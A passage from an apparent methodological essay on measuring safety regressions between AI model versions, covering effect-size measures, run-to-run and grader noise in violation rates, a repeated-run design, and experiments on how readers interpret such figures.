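| Paired CL | 0.505 | 0.55 |

The effect sizes now differ between two updates with the same violation rates, so the defenders are right that richer data restore information. A larger effect size here means the change affected more prompts, not that it produced more violations. That can still matter, because someone who keeps retrying could eventually get a harmful response from any of the 200 prompts. With real data, chance would add noise to these figures, since a prompt that fails in a tenth of runs will pass all ten about 35% of the time.

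Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, warns against using CL to choose between treatments but accepts part of the case for it. In the comments below the post, a reader describes using CL to compare the same person's ratings of two items, and Eckles agrees that pairing "avoids a lot of the interpretive problems", though measurement error remains. Eckles also accepts the unpaired form for measuring how much one group stands out from another. A developer might use it this way to compare its model's severity scores with a rival's on different prompts.

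Pairing doesn't remove the need to decide how bad each outcome is. Eckles quotes the statistician Thomas Lumley, who argues that whether a treatment is good depends on how much better or worse it makes people as well as on how many it affects. The scores on the three prompts could go from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 1 in one update, to 3, 1 and 2 in the next, and back to 1, 2 and 3 in a third. Each update makes two of the three scores worse, so the paired CL is 0.67 each time. That looks like three regressions in a row, even though the model ends with its original scores. Unpaired CL can produce the same kind of cycle. Lumley concludes that ranking all possible results consistently requires a numerical value for each outcome.

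Some existing evaluations meet the conditions for a useful paired CL. OpenAI's comparison of coding agents and the study of pediatric consultations both graded models on the same cases, and RefusalBench ran every prompt several times. In such evaluations, the share of prompts with worse responses and the typical size of the change could show a small decline across many prompts that a pass-or-fail cutoff would miss. The coding comparison would still need a separate count of the highest ratings because they were rare.

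The conditions don't hold for the violation rates in most system cards. The 5.4-point multilingual rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash converts to an OVL of 0.946 and a CL of 0.527, but readers can't work out the missing rates or the number of newly failing prompts from either figure.

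## How much of the changed share is random variation

Some prompts whose outcome changes between two versions would also have changed if the evaluator had run the old version twice. The self-disagreement rate is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two runs of the same version. A changed share of 5% is mostly chance if that rate is 4%, but nearly all of it reflects a difference between the versions if the rate is 0.5%.

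A single pair of runs can get the direction of a change wrong. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making a small reasoning model safer. They tested the original and the retrained versions on 200 harmful prompts at temperature 0. One retrained version's violation rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's in the first test, but 5.5 points lower in a repeat with the same models and recorded settings. With eight responses per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to 1.6).

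### Why the same model gives different answers

The most obvious cause of random variation is token sampling. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same response.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1.0 gives about 1.008. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each sum is rounded back to 1.

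The order of addition can vary with the type and number of processors and with the other requests a server is handling. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of these differences. A user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers because other people's requests changed in between. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable, but not the arithmetic.

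A rounding error can change which token the model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, so long responses are the least repeatable. On a mathematics contest with 30 questions, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 hardware and batch settings, all at temperature 0. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating in 32-bit precision almost eliminated the variation.

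Graders also add variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a language model used as a grader agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different graders agreed with each other 76% of the time. Latif and colleagues had a grader label the same saved responses five times, and all five labels matched for 98.7% of the responses. The instability in their results therefore came mainly from the responses, and repeated grading would not have revealed it.

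Different graders disagreed much more. On the same set of responses, Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. In a comparison of two training stages of another model, OLMo 3, one stage's violation rate was 17 points higher than the other's by Haiku's labels and 7 points lower by Opus's. Changing graders between versions can therefore create or reverse a measured regression. A repeatable grader is also not necessarily correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two graders with nine human raters and found that stable scores can still agree poorly with people's.

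### Repeated refusals on 876 prompts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this variation for refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

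Those percentages are much higher than the self-disagreement rate, because 20 runs give a prompt many chances to change. Even with five runs, the percentage of changed prompts overstates how often two runs disagree. If a prompt gets the same label four times and a different one once, it counts as changed, but two of its five runs picked at random will differ only 40% of the time. Larsen also gives the average share of runs with each prompt's most common label, which can be combined with the percentage of changed prompts to put limits on the disagreement between two runs.

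| | Any change in five runs, temperature 0 | Two runs differ, temperature 0 | Any change in five runs, temperature 1 | Two runs differ, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 2.4% to 2.8% | 12.6% | 6.1% to 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 2.5% to 3.0% | 23.6% | 12.1% to 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 4.6% to 5.6% | 22.8% | 11.4% to 13.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 5.7% to 6.6% | 18.4% | 9.2% to 11.0% |

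The self-disagreement rate is therefore roughly half the headline figure. Still, at temperature 0 all four models have rates above the 2.0% changed share in Table 1, and at temperature 1 all four are above the 5.0% in Tables 2 and 3.

A pass-or-fail test would show less variation, because some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs, the average share of prompts with any change falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as violations, and to 11.4% if they count as passes. The unstable prompts, those whose most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, were concentrated in certain topics. They included nearly nine in ten of the copyright requests but none of the 15 self-harm requests.

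Some of the variation came from the grader. A second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label as Haiku to 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. When Larsen compared pairs of word-for-word identical responses, Haiku gave them different labels 0.4% of the time for Llama and 3.6% of the time for Qwen 2.5, so an evaluator can't assume that grader noise measured on one model will be the same on another. At temperature 0, at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts with a changed label had five identical responses, so those changes came only from the grader.

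### Reruns that should have changed nothing

Kübler and colleagues ran similar checks on accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 25,282 questions at temperature 0 under conditions that should not have affected its answers. Repeating the same command changed the outcome on 1.3% of questions. Using one processor instead of eight changed the outcome on 2.4%, using an older type of processor on 2.7%, and using different software on 2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points in these reruns.

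Kübler and colleagues base their main argument against judging a model by its flips on the two compressed variants with changed shares of 8.7% and 9.0%. Only the second had lost accuracy, but a rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would reject both. It would also accept a compressed version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B that had flips on only 4.2% of questions but had lost 0.61 points of accuracy (p ≈ 0.00001). They are therefore right that the number of flips is a poor criterion for lost accuracy.

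They also argue that there is "no principled way to formulate a null hypothesis about flips", since some flips happen even when nothing has changed. But a safety evaluator who didn't test flips would have only tests of the average, which can't detect offsetting failures like those in Table 3. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate how many flips would have happened even if nothing had changed.

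### Subtracting the changes that would have happened anyway

For one prompt, let u be the probability that the old version gives a violating response and v the probability that the new version does. Assume that separate runs are independent.

1. The two versions differ if exactly one of them violates. The probability is u(1 − v) + v(1 − u) = u + v − 2uv.
2. Two runs of the old version differ with probability 2u(1 − u), and two runs of the new version with probability 2v(1 − v). The average of these is u + v − u² − v².
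3. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between versions leaves u² + v² − 2uv, which is (u − v)².

Across all prompts, the changed share should therefore exceed the average self-disagreement rate by the mean of (u − v)². This excess is zero only if each prompt's probability of violation is the same under both versions.

Suppose 200 of 2,000 prompts produce a violation a quarter of the time under both versions and the other 1,800 never do. Each version will have about 50 violations. On each of the 200 prompts, the versions will differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, so an evaluator should expect 75 changed prompts, about half of them newly failing, even though the update didn't change any prompt's violation rate.

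Table 3 also has 50 violations per version, but 100 changed prompts. If its violations arose in the same way, we would expect 75 changes by chance, leaving an excess of 25 prompts, or 1.25% of the list. The number of chance changes typically varies by about 7 from the expected 75, so 100 would be surprising for two identical versions.

The expected number depends on how the violations are spread over the prompts, which a single run can't reveal:

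| Prompts that sometimes fail | Chance of a violation in each run | Expected violations per version | Changed prompts expected with no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| 400 | 12.5% | 50 | 87.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 | 97.5 |

In the first case, all 100 changes in Table 3 would be real, and in the last, they would be almost exactly what chance predicts. The last row also gives the maximum, because a version with a violation rate of 2.5% can't have an expected self-disagreement rate above about 4.9%. The high rates for Larsen's models, which refused only 79% to 93% of the time, therefore don't apply to a model that rarely fails.

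Random changes are equally likely in both directions, so half of the average self-disagreement should be subtracted from the newly failing share and half from the newly passing share. If the average in Table 1 were 1.0%, or 20 prompts, subtracting 10 from each count would leave 20 newly failing prompts and no newly passing ones.

The excess can be much smaller than the number of prompts whose behaviour changed, because squaring shrinks small differences. If 20 prompts go from never violating to always violating, the excess is 20 prompts. If 200 prompts go from never violating to violating a tenth of the time, the violation rate rises by the same amount, but the excess is only 2 prompts. A small excess doesn't rule out a slight decline in safety across many prompts, so the evaluator also needs the difference in violation rates.

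Reruns also make it possible to test the null hypothesis that every prompt has the same probability of violation under both versions. With one run per version, swapping the labels "old" and "new" on a prompt leaves the changed share unchanged, so no test is possible. With two runs per version, each prompt has four results. If the versions behave identically, any two of the four are equally likely to be the old ones, so a computer can randomly reassign the labels thousands of times and count how often the excess is at least as large as the observed one.

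Rejecting the null hypothesis would show that behaviour had changed, but someone would still have to read the new failures to judge whether it had become worse. In the harmless compressed variant, 8.7% of outcomes flipped, whereas repeating the original model's run changed only 1.3%. If the variant is about as repeatable as the original, roughly 7 points of its changed share are real differences, even though its accuracy was the same.

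A random failure can still be harmful. In Larsen's data, among prompts on which a model fully complied at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer was about two. If a prompt produces a violation a quarter of the time, a user who tries it five times has a 76% chance of getting at least one. The correction shows how much of the difference between versions is due to chance, but both versions may still be unsafe on the same prompts.

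### Noise from answers and noise from questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance error in a comparison. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. For pass-or-fail results, Wang's formulas contain the same correction. The prediction variance of the difference between two models equals their average self-disagreement rate. The data variance equals the excess (the changed share minus that rate) minus the square of the difference in violation rates.

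In millions of results from mathematics and programming benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Its standard error was about twice that of data noise on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about six times on a set of 500 software tasks, where the comparison was between two training runs that started from the same model. For those two runs, averaging 36 answers per task would let a researcher detect a difference about a quarter as large as with one answer per task.

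Lowering the temperature does not replace averaging. On one programming benchmark, most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at temperature 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the balance could differ for refusals. If the self-disagreement rate in Table 3 were 3.75%, as in the example with 200 uncertain prompts, three quarters of the variance would be prediction noise. Ten responses per prompt from each version would reduce the standard error of the difference in violation rates from 0.50 to about 0.29 points. Unlimited responses would reduce it only to 0.25 points, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

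The choice of prompts can matter more than that calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that any new prompts would be of the same kind. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a Llama model before and after training on mathematics problems. The trained model was clearly less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark but more harmful on another, a disagreement that repeated runs of either benchmark alone would not have revealed.

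Retraining also adds variation, which reruns don't capture. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to how a model was trained. This variation matters to a developer who wants to know whether the new training data caused a regression, but not to one deciding whether to release a particular model, since users will receive that model and not a retrained one.

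### A design with repeated runs

An evaluator can estimate the excess with the following steps:

1. Run the old version at least twice on every prompt, and the new version as many times, on the same hardware and at the temperature that users will get.
2. Grade every response afresh with the same grader, without telling it which version wrote the response.
3. Calculate the share of prompts that differ between two runs of the old version, and do the same for the new version. With more than two runs, average over all pairs.
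4. Calculate the changed share for every pairing of an old run with a new run, and average the results.
5. Subtract the average self-disagreement from the changed share. Get an interval by resampling whole prompts with all of their responses, as Latif and colleagues do.

When every response is graded afresh, random grading errors affect both the self-disagreement rate and the changed share. In the earlier example, where the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the 40 or so false changes would also appear in a rerun of the old version, so the subtraction removes them. It can't remove a consistent error, such as always misreading the new version's style of refusal.

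Rerunning only the old version takes fewer runs but can hide the kind of change the evaluator is looking for. Suppose each of the 200 uncertain prompts produces a violation a quarter of the time under the old version, and the update raises that rate to half for 100 of them and lowers it to zero for the other 100. The old and new versions will differ on 75 prompts on average, and so will two runs of the old version, so the update appears to have changed nothing. Two runs of the new version will differ on only 50 on average. Subtracting the average of the two same-version figures, 62.5, from 75 correctly gives an excess of 12.5 prompts.

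Two runs per version are enough for a rough estimate. If the versions are identical and each of 200 prompts produces a violation a quarter of the time, the standard error of the excess is about 4.6 prompts with two runs of each version, 1.6 with five and 0.8 with ten. With few runs, the calculation must never compare a run with itself. Wang found that without such a correction, estimates of the data variance from five answers per question were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

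The evaluator should keep each prompt's violation frequency instead of reducing it to a majority label. Larsen measures reliability by how often a few runs match the majority label of all the runs, but a majority label discards occasional failures. With ten runs per version, only about 4 of the 200 prompts that produce violations a quarter of the time would have a majority of violations, so a version with a true violation rate of 2.5% would appear to have a rate of about 0.2%.

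If repeating the whole evaluation is impractical, the evaluator can rerun only the changed prompts. For Table 3, ten new responses from each version on each of the 100 changed prompts would take 2,000 responses, as many as running both versions once more on the full list. The evaluator must leave out the original responses because they determined which prompts were rerun. If both versions violate two or three times in ten on a prompt, the original change was probably random. If the old version never violates and the new version does so nine times, the failure is real and new, and a person should read that prompt first. This check can't find prompts that became worse but happened to have the same outcome in the first comparison, so it doesn't estimate the excess for the whole list.

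## Whether readers decide better with these figures

Advocates of the overlap coefficient (OVL) and the common-language effect size (CL) believe that these figures help people who aren't statisticians. Researchers have tested similar claims on thousands of people.

The experiments measure whether readers understand a figure, whether they judge the size of the difference accurately, and whether they make a better choice. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In the earlier graded example, a manager could correctly repeat that the new version's response is more severe in 56 of 100 random pairs, conclude that little has changed, and release a model whose violation rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.2%.

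### Understanding the figure

Brooks, Dalal and Nolan ran the first experiments on this question, reported in *Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?* (2014). They described the benefits of training programs either with traditional measures, such as the correlation r and its square, or with newer ones that included CL. Participants found the newer measures easier to understand and more useful. They also rated programs described with the newer measures as more effective and were willing to pay more for them.

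People's opinion of how well they understand a figure is weaker evidence than a test of their understanding. A higher payment also doesn't mean a better decision, since people who offer more for a program that barely works make a worse choice. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) point out in *Putting scientific results in perspective* that Brooks and colleagues had no correct price to compare the answers with.

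The traditional measures may simply have looked small. If two groups' averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, r is about 0.12 and r² about 0.015, so group membership explains 1.5% of the variation. CL for the same difference is 57%, which sounds much more impressive.

For OVL, the psychologist Paul Hanel and colleagues asked people to rank three statements about the same difference between men and women. A statement that the two groups' answers overlapped by 83% was clearer to participants than one that gave Cohen's d as 0.43. This study, too, measured preference rather than understanding.

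### Judging the size of a difference

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) used a task with a correct answer. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder across ice, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time, 7 percentage points more than the standard one. Renting it was therefore worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who wanted to maximise average winnings.

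In the first experiment, 1,743 online participants passed an attention check. Some saw a graph with 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average distance, which were narrow because they came from 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover the range of individual slides. Participants shown confidence intervals would pay 80 Ice Dollars on average and expected to win 86% of the time, compared with 50 Ice Dollars and 67% for those shown prediction intervals. Both groups overestimated the benefit, but those who saw confidence intervals did so by much more, apparently because they mistook a precise average for a predictable result.

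A second experiment, with 1,830 participants, added a much better boulder with a 76% chance of winning. Among participants who saw confidence intervals, the average estimate of the chance of winning rose by only 3 percentage points between the two boulders, although the true chance rose by 19. Among those who saw prediction intervals or an animation of individual slides, the average estimate rose by 10. Participants who saw confidence intervals were therefore also worse at telling a small effect from a large one.

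Kim and colleagues used the same task to test CL directly, in four experiments with almost 5,000 people. In the experiment that gives the best evidence for CL, 1,800 participants first answered after seeing the graph with confidence intervals. Most then received one more piece of information and could revise their answers. The error in the price they would pay fell by an average of 53% among those told they could expect to win 57 times in 100. The control group, which could revise its answers without new information, hardly changed them.

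Telling people the range of individual slides, or comparing the boulder's advantage to the height difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls, reduced the error by amounts that did not differ significantly from CL's. Calling the difference "small" helped significantly less than CL, which is a reason to doubt that a phrase like Google DeepMind's "regressed slightly" gives readers enough information. Even after revising their answers, participants still offered well over 17.5 Ice Dollars on average.

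Experts make similar mistakes, so a safety team can't assume that its statistical training will prevent them. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty in the averages often overestimated treatment effects, while those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied were more accurate.

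The evidence on displays of overlap is more mixed. In one of Hanel's experiments, 291 people rated the similarity of two groups from 0 ("very different") to 100 ("very similar"). When the true overlap was 80%, the average answer was 78 for people who saw two overlapping bell curves, 65 for those who saw bar charts and 57 for those who saw overlapping histograms. The histograms led to the least accurate answers, even though they also showed the overlap. It is debatable whether 57 was wrong, because people rated similarity and weren't asked to estimate the shared area.

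Another of these experiments compared the values of British and Polish people. According to Science Trends, participants who saw graphs that emphasised differences estimated the similarity at 28%, but the average overlap was 88%. Those graphs were bar charts whose vertical axis showed only part of the scale. Participants who saw bar charts with the full scale gave about the same answers as those who saw overlapping curves, so showing the full scale was enough to correct the mistake.

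Readers also need some indication of an effect's size. In *Effect Size Matters*, Stewart-Williams describes two experiments in which people read about a mathematics curriculum or an energy bar. Participants who were not told the size of the benefit responded much like those who were told it was large. Readers of a system card that reports a "statistically significant regression" without its size may likewise respond as if the regression were large.

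### Results that may not carry over to safety

Participants in the boulder experiments at first greatly overestimated the treatment's effect, so any information that made it look less impressive improved their answers. Nobody knows whether readers of a safety report start by overestimating or underestimating a rise in violations. If they underestimate it, a CL of 0.505 would make their judgement worse, because it makes the rise look small.

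In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, with 750 participants, the simple description that led to the smallest pricing error was that the special boulder slid "4% further". That description doesn't give enough information to calculate the right price, and it probably worked because 4% sounds small. If a violation rate rises from 2% to 3%, the equivalent description is that violations rose by 50%, which sounds large.

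The misunderstanding that CL corrected is also less likely with pass-or-fail results, because the violation rate determines their spread. Average distances of 100 and 104 metres don't show how much individual boulder slides vary. Average severity scores have the same limitation, so these experiments support reporting CL mainly for graded results.

These experiments are also weak evidence against reporting an interval for the difference in violation rates. The boulder graphs showed a separate confidence interval for each average, so people had to infer the size of the effect from the gap between them. An interval such as "0.4 to 1.6 additional violations per 100 prompts" gives the size of the effect directly. People could still misread it, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

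### Choosing well

People do make a choice in the boulder task, but it is one that suits CL unusually well. Each participant competes once, and the prize depends only on who wins, so they need to know only the chance of winning, which is what CL measures.

A release decision affects many requests. Over ten million requests like those in Table 1, the rise from 2% to 3% would add about 100,000 violations. For someone who sends a single request, the chance of a violation rises by only one percentage point, but the developer is responsible for the total. Hofman and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both say that they studied decisions by individuals, and that policymakers may care more about averages.

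People who judge the size of a difference more accurately don't necessarily make better decisions either. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) measured people's estimates of effect size and their decisions separately for eight kinds of graph. The designs that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. Marking the averages on the graphs slightly biased both.

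The p-value also has problems as a guide to decisions. Gelman (2017) discusses research by McShane and Gal, who found that even statisticians tend to treat evidence as a yes or a no depending on whether the p-value is below 0.05. A reader with this habit would reach opposite conclusions about Table 2 depending on which version of McNemar's test the evaluator used. A non-inferiority margin also gives a yes or a no, but its threshold is at least an amount of harm that someone has chosen.

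### "99% overlap" and "half as many failures again"

Both phrases accurately describe a rise from 2% to 3%. The first compares all the responses, most of which are harmless under either version, and the second compares only the failures. Each phrase could also describe other changes that call for a different decision.

| Description of a rise from 2% to 3% | Another change that fits it |
|---|---|
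| The results overlap by 99% | A fall from 3% to 2% |
| CL is 50.5% | A rise from 20% to 21% |
| Violations rose by one percentage point | A rise from 20% to 21% |
| There are half as many failures again | A rise from 0.02% to 0.03% |
| The violation rate rose from 2% to 3% | None |
| Violations rose from 40 to 60 in 2,000 prompts | None |

Only the last two descriptions identify the change, and the last also includes the number of prompts. A reader can work out every other description in the table from those counts.

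Relative changes also make a regression look larger than an improvement of the same size. A regression from 2% to 3% is an increase of a half, but an improvement from 3% to 2% is a decrease of only a third. A developer that reported relative changes for improvements and overlap for regressions could make almost any series of updates look good.

None of the experiments compared these two phrases, so the size of their effect on decisions is unknown. Hofman and colleagues' results suggest it could be considerable, since people who read the same caption were willing to pay an average of 54 Ice Dollars when the graph showed prediction intervals and 72 when it showed confidence intervals.

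### When the developer chooses the format

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose the format in which a regression looks smallest, which for pass-or-fail results will usually be OVL. Hanel and colleagues recommend showing the overlap between social groups partly because it improves people's attitudes to the other group. In their experiment, British participants who saw overlapping curves thought they could get along with Polish people more easily than did those who saw bar charts with a shortened axis. That is a good reason to use overlap against prejudice, but in a safety report the format could make readers more comfortable with an update whether or not they should be.

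Adding the missing information in a caption or appendix may not be enough. In half of the groups in Hofman and colleagues' first experiment, the caption explained both kinds of interval while the graph showed only one. This reduced the gap in willingness to pay from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. A developer that puts "99% overlap" in its summary and the violation rates in an appendix should expect many readers to rely mainly on the summary.

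It is safest to choose the format before the results are known and to use it for both improvements and regressions. Both violation rates should come first, as counts out of the same number of prompts. If the developer adds CL for severity scores, the experiments support using a phrase like "in 56 of 100 random pairs", with an interval next to it, instead of a bare decimal.

### An experiment on release decisions

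None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to release an AI model. A study that did so would need cases with a correct answer, which researchers could create by simulation:

1. Simulate pairs of model versions whose true violation rates are known, and generate results for each pair on 2,000 prompts. Include improvements, regressions and pairs with no difference.
2. Give every participant the same stakes. For example, releasing the new version earns 150 points, but every 1,000 additional violations over ten million requests cost one point. Release is then the right choice if the true rise is below 1.5 percentage points.
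3. Let participants pay a few points for another 2,000 prompts before they decide. Without this option, a measure of uncertainty would have little value, and the experiment would favour formats that leave it out.
4. Assign each participant at random to one format: a p-value alone, OVL and CL, both violation rates with an interval for the difference, the newly failing and newly passing counts, or a test against a 1.5-point margin.
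5. Ask separately what the figure means, how many additional violations to expect per million requests, and whether to release the model. Score the decisions in points.

The cases should be balanced between those where release is right and those where delay is right. If release were right in most of them, a format that made everyone more lenient would appear to improve decisions.

If one format led to the right decision 60% of the time and another 70%, the researchers would need about 350 people per format, each making one decision, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many people who approve releases, so each person would have to judge many cases. The analysis would then have to treat people as the sample, for the same reason that an evaluator treats prompts, not responses, as the sample.

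The researchers could test framing in the same study by describing one safety regression as "99% overlap" to some participants and "50% more failures" to others. Some participants in each group would also see the two violation rates. If seeing the rates eliminated the difference between the groups' decisions, developers could choose their own wording as long as they published the rates next to it. If the difference remained, developers would need a common standard for the wording.
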